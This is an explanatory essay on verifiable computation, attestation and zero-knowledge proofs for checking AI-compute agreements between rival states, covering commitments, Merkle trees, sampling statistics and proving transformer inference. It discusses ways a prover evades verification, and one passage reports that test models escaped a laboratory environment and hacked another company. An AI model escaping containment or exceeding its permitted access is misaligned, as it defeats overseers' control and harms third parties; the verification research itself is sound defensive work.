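# Verifiable computation and attestation between parties who distrust each other

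## What parties who distrust each other need to prove

Verifiable computation is the branch of computer science that studies how to convince someone that a computation was done as claimed, when that person neither ran it nor trusts whoever did. In attestation, one of its tools, a piece of hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. Industry developed much of this technology for commercial reasons, such as letting a customer rent a stranger's computer and still rely on the results. Researchers now want to know whether the same techniques could let rival companies and states check each other's use of AI.

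Suppose State A and State B sign an agreement about one large data centre on State A's territory. State A has declared the site, meaning it has reported the building and the chips inside it to State B. It promises that the chips will run only AI models from a list both governments have approved. State B wants to check this because neither government believes the other's assurances, but State A will not let it see the models, the code that runs them or customers' data.

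Sending an inspector would tell State B little. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that a person without special tools learns essentially nothing about what a computer is computing by being in the same room. State B cannot find out remotely by questioning State A's public chatbots either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explains that the data centre may do work that never reaches the public, and that a dishonest operator might recognise the test questions and fake the answers.

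### Prover and verifier

State A is the *prover* here, the party that makes a claim about its own computation and must support it. State B is the *verifier*, the party that checks the claim and does not trust the prover. Baker and colleagues take both terms from a 1985 paper by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her co-authors. The terms describe roles, so if State B also has a data centre under the agreement, the states swap roles for that site. A prover can also be a private company, and a verifier can be an international agency.

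A check is useful to these two parties only if it has three properties. The first, which cryptographers call completeness, is that true claims pass. The second, which they call soundness, is that false claims fail with high probability, whatever the prover tries. The third is that State B learns as little as possible beyond whether the claim is true.

Any two of these are easy to achieve together. If State B accepts every claim, honest claims pass and no secrets leak, but lies pass too. If it rejects every claim, lies fail and the secrets are safe, but an honest State A can never clear itself. If State A hands over everything, State B can judge correctly but also obtains the models. The mechanisms in this field are designed to achieve all three at once, and some come much closer than others. A well-designed cryptographic proof leaves a liar a negligible chance of success. With a power meter,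 that chance is large enough to matter, and honest work can also set off false alarms. If State B makes one check a day, and each check has a one per cent chance of flagging innocent work, it will falsely accuse State A between three and four times a year on average, which may be too often between rival governments.

State B may also have secrets to protect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a test that measures what a model knows about biological weapons. Writing the test requires some of that knowledge, and the questions may reveal it. A prover that knows the questions in advance can also train a model to pass the test while defeating its purpose. Baker and colleagues describe one remedy, a program that both sides approve beforehand and that outputs only "pass" or "fail". A thousand such answers carry at most a thousand bits of information, while a one-terabyte model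 file holds eight trillion. Even so, a one-bit answer to a well-chosen question ("does the model use this technique?") could reveal something valuable, so the parties also have to agree on what State B may ask.

### Weights, hashes, commitments and signatures

*Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills a one-terabyte file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Training* is the process that sets the weights. For a language model, chips process enormous amounts of text and, after each batch, adjust the weights slightly so that the model predicts the text better. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce outputs, as when a customer in State A types a question and gets an answer. A *workload* is any such job, whether a training run or a single answer. State A's promise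 rules out training a new model at the site as well as inference with an unlisted one, because a newly trained model is not yet on any list.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a terabyte of weights into 64 characters, and changing one weight produces an unrelated hash. The approved list can therefore contain only hashes, so State B never needs to hold the models. However, if State A compresses a listed model to run it more cheaply, or retrains it slightly, the hash changes and the model no longer matches the list, even if the change was harmless. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the surrounding software, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, so a careful list would specify the exact software too.

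A *commitment* is a published value that fixes data now and lets its owner reveal the data for checking later. It is usually made by hashing the data *m* together with a long random number *r* and publishing the result, *c* = H(*m*, *r*). The random number prevents others from finding the data by guessing. If State A published only the hash of a log entry that reads either "training" or "inference", State B could hash both words and see which one matched. To open the commitment, State A discloses *m* and *r*, and State B recomputes *c* to check that it matches. State A cannot find a different entry that gives the same value, so it cannot change the entry after publishing *c*, though the entry may have been false when State A wrote it.

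A *digital signature* ties a message to whoever holds a particular secret key. The holder computes the signature with the secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. If a power meter at the data centre signs every reading, State A cannot alter a reading on its way out of the building without State B noticing. But the signature shows only where the reading came from and that nobody changed it afterwards. If someone has tampered with the meter, State B receives a false reading with a valid signature.

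### Four questions that are easy to confuse

State B's worry that State A is cheating involves four questions, and evidence that answers one can leave the other three unanswered.

*Was this computation done correctly?* State A reports that a listed model received a certain input and produced a certain output, but a different model may have produced the output. Three kinds of mechanism address this problem. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the statement is true without revealing anything else. Recomputation runs the workload again and compares the results. Attestation relies on the chip to sign a statement about the software it is running.

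*Was it the permitted computation?* State A could prove exactly which model it ran and still be in violation, because the model might not be on the list. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish a prover that makes a false declaration from one that truthfully declares something against the rules and hopes the verifier overlooks it. In the running example, the verifier can check for a violation by comparing a commitment to the weights in use with the hashes on the list. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' report on a research meeting, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful, since test results for one version may not hold for a modified one. It also quotes a public commitment by the AI company Anthropic to build a prototype that would "sign" outputs as the work of a specific set of weights. Other agreements would need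 other comparisons. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives two examples of claims to verify, that certain chips do only inference and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo has a commercial interest because it builds verification hardware, but its examples show how much the evidence a verifier needs depends on the wording of the rule.

State B needs some measure of State A's total computation, because State A could prove every statement it makes about half of its chips and train a forbidden model on the other half. Proofs about individual workloads can't rule this out, because they cover only the workloads State A chose to declare. One candidate for measuring the total is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a data link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) argues that if the verifier hashes and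 timestamps all traffic into and out of the data centre, and the prover can later show that its declared workloads account for that traffic, there is no room for undeclared work. The paper explicitly leaves aside which workloads the rules should allow and whether the declared ones comply.

Electrical power is another measure of the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in a declared inference workload, because training repeats the same steps in a regular rhythm. Over a long run, the method catches most disguised cases within a day, but it is less effective if the prover varies the real work in each step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current that a single Nvidia H200 chip draws during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. None of these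 instruments covers a building that State B does not know about, so Baker and colleagues treat hidden sites as a separate problem from undeclared use of known sites. For hidden sites, State B depends more on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and chip tracking. Baker and colleagues also limit their claims to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, because smaller violations can fall within the margin of error.

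*Is the model safe?* State A might follow the agreement exactly and still run a listed model that helps someone build a weapon, because the tests used to compile the list missed the danger. The relevant mechanisms are tests of the model's behaviour. Cryptography can at most show that a particular model obtained a particular score, and whether that score means the model is safe depends on the quality of the test. Baker and colleagues say that writing technical rules that achieve their policy aims is a separate, unsolved problem.

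The separation is useful in practice because a cheat needs only one gap. If State B would catch a false declaration 99 times in 100 but undeclared work only 20 times in 100, a rational cheat would choose undeclared work, and the agreement as a whole would offer roughly 20 per cent detection. Spending more on a better proof of correctness would then add almost nothing to State B's chance of catching a cheat. Baker and colleagues propose this weakest-link rule, which treats the lowest detection rate as the rate for the whole agreement, as an approximation. It does not cover a prover that spreads small violations over several gaps.

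The timing of a check also matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a classification of proposed policies, distinguishes checks on chip activity, which catch a forbidden workload while it runs, from audits of declared training runs, which expose a false declaration afterwards. It separately lists hardware limits on what a chip can do and authorisations that approve work in advance. The difference in timing is large for a rule against training, because if an audit finds the violation a month late, State A already has the weights.

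### Why demand has grown

In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and several dozen colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. They asked, among other things, how a developer could verify that its competitors were following best practice rather than cutting corners to get ahead. They proposed moving from principles to verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can make more or less likely, though they conceded that some important claims can't be verified this way. Three of their ten recommendations concerned hardware: security features for specialised AI chips, government funding of computing power that academics could use to check companies' claims, and precise accounting of the computing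 power a project uses. They noted that an auditor with such accounts might see that a company had more computing power than it had reported using. Some of this hardware is now available. Harack notes that recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it.

By 2026 the same problem had become one of coordination between rivals. On 17 May the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers for the workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD). Their account, *AViD Workshop 2026*, attributes the demand for verification to the fact that some leaders of the leading developers would prefer a collective slowdown but have little reason to slow down alone. In late July more than 1,000 employees of those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter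 which states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague". Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that the letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company. The headline goes further than the letter, in which the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement by the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws, who called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework without waiting. Baker and colleagues had judged in 2025 that a determined state could probably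 still get around checks based on chips, network taps and sensors, and that only substantial further research would change this.

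## Committing to records and checking a random sample

A large data centre handles far more requests than State B could check one by one. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of 200,000 AI chips serving about 17 billion requests a day. State B can still learn a lot about such a site from a few thousand records, provided State A must commit to all its records before it learns which ones State B will check. The procedure has five steps.

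1. State A logs every workload. The record of one answer to a user might contain the hash of the model, the question, the answer, the time and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
2. State A makes a commitment to each record, with a fresh random number each time, and sends the commitments to State B. It keeps the records themselves.
3. Once State B has the commitments, a random draw determines which records it will check.
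4. State A opens those records.
5. State B checks each opened record against its commitment, and then tests whether the record is true, for example by running the workload again.

In Cankaya's design, State A opens the records inside an isolated facility at the data centre. The facility outputs only the verdict, so State B never reads customers' questions. Some governments may find even this too intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that repeating a workload requires access to its code, and a government might one day guard that code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

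If State A can't produce a selected record, or produces one that doesn't match its commitment, it fails the check outright. A softer rule would let it claim to have lost every incriminating record. Cankaya is more lenient when the record matches its commitment but the repeated computation gives a different answer. The two sides then investigate, because a technical fault could also explain the difference. Repeating the computation is necessary because "a valid hash alone does not certify execution", as stated in *ReplayAudit* (2026), a proposal for checking companies that retrain models for customers.

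A training run can last for months, so *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking such runs, divides it into short segments. For each segment, the prover records the model's state at the start, the data used and the weights at the end. The verifier can then load one starting point and repeat that segment alone. To save space, the prover deletes the records of segments that the random draw doesn't select. Cankaya would keep the records for longer, so that State B can recheck old ones with better software and a cheat has to worry about future methods as well as current ones.

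### One hash for the whole log

Making commitments takes little compute, but storing them can take a lot of space. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a laptop committed to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second, and each commitment took up about 67 bytes. At 17 billion requests a day, State B would receive more than a terabyte of commitments daily.

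A *Merkle tree* reduces them to a single hash. State A hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the *root*, remains. With four records and a hash function H, the tree looks like this:

```
               root = H(h12, h34)
              /                  \
      h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /        \            /        \
      h1          h2        h3          h4
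      |           |         |           |
   record 1    record 2  record 3    record 4
```

State A sends only the root. If the draw selects record 3, State A discloses that record, its random number, and the hashes h4 and h12. State B computes h3 from the record and its random number, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this root differs from the one State A sent, State A has failed the check. State B also sees h4, the hash of a record that was not drawn, but that record's own random number keeps its contents hidden.

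Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to each opening. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which applies the method to the parts of a model file, estimates that opening one part takes about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. A log of 17 billion records would need 34 hashes per opening.

Merkle trees already protect web browsing. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies how to use them in public logs of the certificates that identify websites, including logs that grow. Suppose State A adds three records to the four above. The new root is the hash of the old root together with the hash of a branch that holds the new records. If State A discloses that branch hash, State B can confirm that the first four records are still there and unchanged. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions to different people. If an international agency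 also checks the site, it and State B should compare the roots they have received.

### How many records to check

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and State B picks one at random. The chance that it picks a true record is 1 − *p*. If it makes *n* independent picks, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

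The results depend heavily on how rare the false records are:

| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

To find the sample size for a given confidence level, State B sets the formula equal to that level and solves for *n*. For 95 per cent confidence against a rate of 0.1 per cent, *n* is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 2,995 checks. At 95 per cent confidence, the number of checks is roughly three divided by the rate State B wants to rule out.

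The formula does not include the size of the data centre, because the chance that a single pick is false depends on the share of false records. If that share is 1 per cent, the chance is the same in a log of 30,000 records as in one of 17 billion. The formula assumes that State B might pick the same record twice. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* gives the exact formula for sampling without repeats. Avoiding repeats is slightly better for the verifier, but the difference is negligible in a large log.

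A fixed share of a larger log is a larger number of requests, though. In the log of 17 billion requests, 0.1 per cent is 17 million. If State B cares about a violation of a fixed size, the sample has to grow with the site, because the violation is a smaller share of a larger site. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates this for inspections of individual chips that save occasional snapshots of their memory. The target is a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within 30 days of its end. An owner of 1,000 chips would face 243 inspections a year, and an owner of 100,000 chips about 24,300. Larger runs are easier to find because they occupy more chips. For a run about 30 times as large as GPT-3's, the owner of 100,000 chips would face 771 inspections a year.

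### A cheat who fears exposure

A one-in-three chance of detection deters only an opponent who minds being caught. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, argue that many real opponents do. Cryptographers had mostly designed for two extremes, a party that follows the rules but tries to learn extra from the messages it sees, and a party that will do anything. Protecting against the second kind takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell added the *covert adversary*, a party willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught, and they expected to find it in business, politics and diplomacy.

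Their definition requires a protocol to detect any attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, which they call the deterrence factor. In their protocol, one party sends two encrypted copies of a program. The second party opens one at random to inspect and uses the remaining copy, so a single faulty copy has a one-half chance of exposure. With ten copies, the chance rises to nine-tenths. These probabilities apply to each attempt, so a party that cheats in one per cent of its dealings can be exposed in at most one per cent of them, even if the protocol detects every attempt.

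How high the probability must be depends on what the cheat stands to gain and lose. Let *q* be the chance of detection, *G* the gain from cheating undetected and *L* the loss from exposure. On average a cheat loses *qL* and gains (1 − *q*)*G*, so cheating does not pay if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*, which is the same as *q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 50 and *L* is 100, *q* must exceed one third. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, State B can reach that with 406 checks, compared with 2,995 for 95 per cent confidence. But if *G* is 1,900, perhaps because the forbidden model would bring a military advantage, even 95 per cent is only just enough.

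Repeated cheating is easier to catch, because the cheat has to escape detection every time. If State B makes 300 checks a day, it has a 25.9 per cent chance of detecting a 0.1 per cent rate of cheating on the first day and about a 95 per cent chance within ten days.

### When the assumptions fail

If State A can predict the sample, it only has to be honest about the records in it. *ReplayAudit* and *SciCheck* therefore use random numbers generated after the commitments. *SciCheck* suggests taking them from the next block of a blockchain, a public ledger. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* uses a beacon, a service that publishes random numbers. Two states that trust no outside source could each commit to a number, then reveal both numbers and add them. Refusing to reveal a number would count as a failure.

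State A must also be limited to submitting one log for each day. If it could submit several, it could wait for a favourable draw and present that log as the real one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* warns of a similar problem, where a participant who can register new identities for free can start again under a new name each time.

The formula also assumes that State B recognises every false record it opens. If it recognises only half of them, it needs about twice as many checks, and if State A can make false records that always pass, no sample is large enough. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) examined AI systems whose output varies from run to run, so a verifier must tolerate some difference between the claimed result and a repeat run. Changing the rule for comparing the two improved detection where a larger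 sample had not. Under both rules, some fabrications still passed, including one that reversed a fact.

Sampling is also weak against a single decisive act, such as giving an answer that explains how to build a weapon. That answer leaves only one false record, while a forbidden training run leaves many. With 3,000 checks among 17 billion records, State B's chance of finding it is about one in six million. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* makes the same point about tampering with a model file, where the verifier has to check nearly everything as the number of altered parts falls towards one.

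Finally, the check deters State A only if State A fears exposure. A government that plans to leave the agreement, or that expects a lead its rivals can't reverse, may not care what State B discovers next month. State A also can't be allowed to escape exposure by refusing the check. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

### False alarms

Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol never accuse an honest party of cheating. Real equipment does not meet this standard. If State B makes 1,000 checks a day, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of flagging an honest record, it will get one false alarm a day on average.

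If State B punishes every alarm, State A will be punished on most days whether or not it cheats, so it gains much less by being honest. Let *f* be the chance that an honest State A is punished. The condition for deterrence becomes (*q* − *f*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*G*. With the earlier values of *G* = 50 and *L* = 100, a 20 per cent chance of wrongful punishment raises the required *q* from 33 to 47 per cent.

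State B could instead accuse State A only when at least five records fail in one day. An honest State A would then face an accusation slightly more than once a year. But if State A falsified 0.1 per cent of its records, it would reach five failures on only about one day in twenty, so a one-day violation would probably succeed. A longer violation would be visible in the totals, since over 30 days State B would expect about 30 failures from an honest site and 60 from a site that falsified records at this rate. This comparison works only if both sides know the normal error rate, and State A benefits if that rate is high, because its false records then look like ordinary faults.

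Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before relying on it, and to agree on stages of investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest further sampling, focused investigation and partial penalties when findings are ambiguous. A second check can clear an alarm caused by a random fault, but it won't help if the software misjudges the same record every time. The two governments may also disagree about what an alarm means.

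### Work missing from the log

Like any check on declared workloads, sampling misses work that State A never logged. A hidden training run adds nothing to *p*, so State B could open every record and find nothing wrong.

Shavit's solution is to sample chips as well as records. State B picks serial numbers at random, and inspectors confirm that State A still has those chips, read the logs stored on them and look for signs of tampering. This can expose a chip whose log State A has withheld, but only if State B knows that the chip exists. Shavit also accepts that some chips would have to be exempt, because AI chips do other work such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way to tell that work from training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* instead proposes recording the site's traffic with network taps, so that State B doesn't have to rely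 on State A's log.

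## Zero-knowledge proofs that a model was run as claimed

When State B opens a sampled record, it still has to find out whether the record is true. It could run the workload again, but that takes as much computing as the original run and requires access to the model. Instead, State A can produce a zero-knowledge proof, a file of evidence that a listed model gave the recorded answer. State B can check the file without holding the weights, and an ordinary processor is enough because checking a calculation can take much less computing than doing it.

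### Freivalds's test

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product. Suppose State A claims that A times B equals C:

```
A = [1  2]     B = [5  6]     C = [19  22]
    [3  4]         [7  8]         [43  50]
```

Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B, so the bottom right entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. To check C without repeating these sums, State B picks a random list of numbers, say (1, 2), and multiplies B by it, which gives (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23). Multiplying A by that result gives (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). State B then multiplies C by (1, 2) and gets (19 + 44, 43 + 100), which is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If State A had written 51 in place of 50, the last number would have been 145 and the claim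 would have failed.

For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes 125 billion multiplications and the test takes 75 million. The test can miss an error. The list (1, 0) would have missed this one because it multiplies the false entry by zero. If State B picks each number at random from *q* possible values, a false product passes with probability at most 1/*q*. State A must also make its claim before it learns the list. If it had known that State B would use (1, 2), it could have written (45, 49) in the bottom row, which also gives 143.

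The test burdens State B, which has to read every number in all three matrices. It also reveals State A's weights to State B, because in a language model one of those matrices holds the weights.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, turns a claim about a long sum into a claim about a single point. The bottom right entry of C is a small example. The formula *a*(*k*) = 3 + *k* gives the bottom row of A, with 3 at *k* = 0 and 4 at *k* = 1. Likewise, *b*(*k*) = 6 + 2*k* gives the right-hand column of B. State A claims that the sum of *a*(*k*) × *b*(*k*) over *k* = 0 and *k* = 1 is 50.

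1. State A multiplies out the product and sends the result, *g*(*k*) = 18 + 12*k* + 2*k*².
2. State B checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. State B picks a random value of *k*, say 5, and computes *g*(5) = 128.
4. State B checks that *a*(5) × *b*(5) = 8 × 16 = 128.

To claim 51, State A would have to send a false formula that passes the second step, such as 18 + 13*k* + 2*k*². At *k* = 5 this gives 133, and State B catches the lie. Two different formulas with a highest term of *k*² agree for at most two values of *k*, so if State B picks from two billion values, State A's chance of escaping detection is about one in a billion. To keep the numbers short, both sides wrap them around at a large prime number *p*, as hours do on a clock.

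Sums in real models are longer. In Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, a row can have 5,120 numbers. The prover pads it with zeros to 8,192, which is 2¹³, and numbers the positions with 13 binary digits. In each of the protocol's 13 rounds, State B replaces one digit with a random value, which halves the number of terms left. To check a whole matrix at once, State B first combines all the matrix's entries using random factors, much as in Freivalds's test.

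### How a commitment hides the weights

In the last step of the example, State B had to work out *b*(5). If B contains the weights, State B can't do this itself. State A therefore commits to the weights in advance, using a type of commitment that lets it prove the formula's value at one chosen point. State B receives that value and a proof that it matches the commitment, but never sees the billions of weights.

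Even one value reveals a little about the weights, and each further value reveals more. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof system from MoonMath.ai that does not disguise these values. He calculates that a client who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could recover every weight in the model, and he recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. A truly zero-knowledge system adds random numbers to the committed formulas, so that the values State B sees no longer depend on the weights. This protection may require little extra computation. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, reports that a tool from his company, Succinct, adds it to one family of proofs with about 3 per cent more proving time, although the mathematics behind the tool had not yet been peer reviewed.

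State A can compute each "random" value itself by hashing all its messages so far, so it doesn't have to exchange messages with State B round by round. This technique, called the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, produces a single file that anyone can check later.

The two states also need to link the commitment to a model on their approved list. Anyone can recompute the commitment for a public model. Solberg warns that the operator must never supply the commitment, because it could then commit to any model. For a secret model, the states would need a trustworthy way to compute the commitment when they add the model to the list.

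### One layer of a transformer

A *transformer* is the type of network behind current language models. It splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and represents each token with 5,120 numbers.

State A must first replace the model with a version that uses only integers. AI chips calculate with floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation, and round the result at every step, whereas a proof works with exact integers. Solberg rounds the weights to integers between −127 and 127 and records a scale factor. With a scale of 1/128, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47. He also specifies how to round at every later step, so that each input has exactly one correct output.

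Inside the layer, normalisation scales each token's numbers to a standard size. Matrix products then prepare the tokens for comparison, and the attention step scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and more matrix products follow.

Sum-check handles the matrix products, but it can't directly handle normalisation, which needs a square root, or softmax, which needs exponentials, because neither is a sum of products. For these steps the two sides agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and State A proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table. Each table in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) has 65,536 rows.

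The usual method for such a *lookup argument* relies on fractions. Suppose each row of the table has a number, and State A used row 2 twice and row 3 once. It declares these counts, and for any value of *Z*

1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 3) = 2/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 3).

The left side lists what State A used, and the right side lists the rows of the table with their counts. If State A had used a made-up row 5, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 5), and no choice of counts could produce that term on the right. State B picks a random *Z*, and a sum-check shows that the two sides are equal at that *Z*.

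Finally, State A links the steps, working backwards from the answer. Each check turns a claim about a step's output into a claim about its input. Once the checks have gone back through the model's first layer, the only claims left are about the question, which State B knows, and the weights, which State B checks against the commitment.

Steps that are easy for a chip to compute can be hard to prove. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. The large matrix products outside the attention step took only four to six seconds in total.

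### From GPT-2 to 400 billion weights

ZKML, a 2024 system, translated models into general-purpose proof programs. According to Wang, it needed about an hour on ordinary processors for a model the size of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million weights. In the same year, zkLLM, designed specifically for language models, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Its developers' project page, the University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, lists the time as 15 minutes.

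*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a system to catch providers who secretly serve a smaller model to save money. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) tested that system on a machine with 192 processor cores. Proving 64 tokens of GPT-2 took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as running the model. Using more than 16 processor threads barely helped, because the threads were waiting for memory.

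Sanjaya and colleagues therefore split the proof into parts, each covering a few layers or a stretch of the text. State A commits to the numbers that pass from one part to the next and uses the same commitment in both proofs, so it can't change the numbers in between. Proving the parts in parallel was up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT. Proving them one after another reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1. Wang also proves each layer separately, and the proofs for a 12-layer model would total only about 83 kilobytes. But he measured complete layers only for models with up to 128 numbers per token, where one layer took 94 seconds on a processor. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token, and his figure of 68 seconds per layer on a graphics chip is a projection.

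These timings are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the computation each proof covers. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) objects that zkGPT is a partial implementation for a single token and that zkLLM covers only certain components. The system it presents proves every token of an answer. It handles 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, or 1,855 a minute when several machines share the work, and checking takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Because each token depends only on the ones before it, State A can prove a whole answer without repeating the generation token by token. It can put the question and the finished answer through the model in one pass and prove that every token follows from the preceding text.

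Solberg's system can prove runs of much larger models. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chip, it proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens. The shorter proof is 135 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proofs also cover two ways an operator could cheat while running the right model. Language models often pick the next token partly at random, and the system derives the random numbers from a value the client supplies, so the operator can't choose numbers that suit it. The proof also shows that the answer stopped where the model's rules require, so the operator can't cut off an inconvenient ending and still have a valid proof of the rest.

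The largest model with a published proof time is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses about 16 billion of them for any one token. Anthropic proved runs of it with a zero-knowledge system called FlashProve. Solberg, comparing FlashProve with his own system, reports that it handles about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each, with a proof of about 19 megabytes per request. By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows the text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but against a looser standard, and FlashProve does not check the random choices in either case.

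The start-up Attestable announced similar speeds in August 2026 for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review by the IT company noze, reports the start-up's figures as 53 tokens per second on one H100, proofs of 4 to 8 mebibytes and checking times under 0.7 seconds. It adds that Attestable had not named the proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the test. A government could not rely on an undisclosed proof system, because its experts could not examine why a proof should be convincing.

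The systems ran on different hardware, so the speeds in this table are only a rough guide:

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | What one proof covers | Hides weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | certain components, according to Gailly and colleagues | yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.4 | one token, according to Gailly and colleagues | yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | the whole answer | yes |
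| Sable | 32 billion weights | 44 | the whole answer, including random choices | no |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion weights | 111 | the next token, by default | yes |
| Attestable | 31 billion weights | 53 | nobody outside has confirmed it | claimed |

### Giving up certainty for speed

A verifier that can tolerate some risk may not need a complete proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random sampling inside a single run of a model. State A commits to every intermediate number in a Merkle tree. State B picks one number in the output and recomputes it from the numbers that feed into it. It then picks one of those at random, recomputes it, and continues back to the input. State A only has to make the commitment and provide a few openings, so producing the evidence takes milliseconds instead of the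 minutes earlier systems took.

Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking isolated numbers, but this often missed a substitution because the differences between two models tended to appear only in the later layers. A path always includes the later layers and ends at the question, which State A can't change. In tests with an image classifier and with Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, checking paths reliably exposed an operator who had used a different model. The researchers also tried to forge intermediate numbers that would pass the check, and failed across millions of paths.

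This is evidence that the method resists the forgeries tested, but the paper leaves open whether a cleverer one would work on language models. The paper proves that if State A changes a single number in a layer of *N* numbers, checking one path detects the change with probability at most 1/*N*. The widest layers inside Qwen2.5-32B have 27,648 numbers, so State B would need to check about 83,000 paths for 95 per cent confidence. The openings also reveal some of the weights. The method is better suited to catching a covert adversary that saves money by serving a cheaper model than a state that would put real effort into forging one important answer.

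### Proofs about training

The proofs described so far cover inference, but State A also promised not to train new models. Proving a training run takes far more computation, because the proof has to cover every adjustment of the weights. The University of Waterloo group reports about one minute per update for networks with 10 million weights. At that speed, 100,000 updates would take 69 days to prove, and a model with 500 billion weights is 50,000 times larger than those networks. Liang and colleagues compiled figures for other systems, including Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes per update for an image classifier of similar size.

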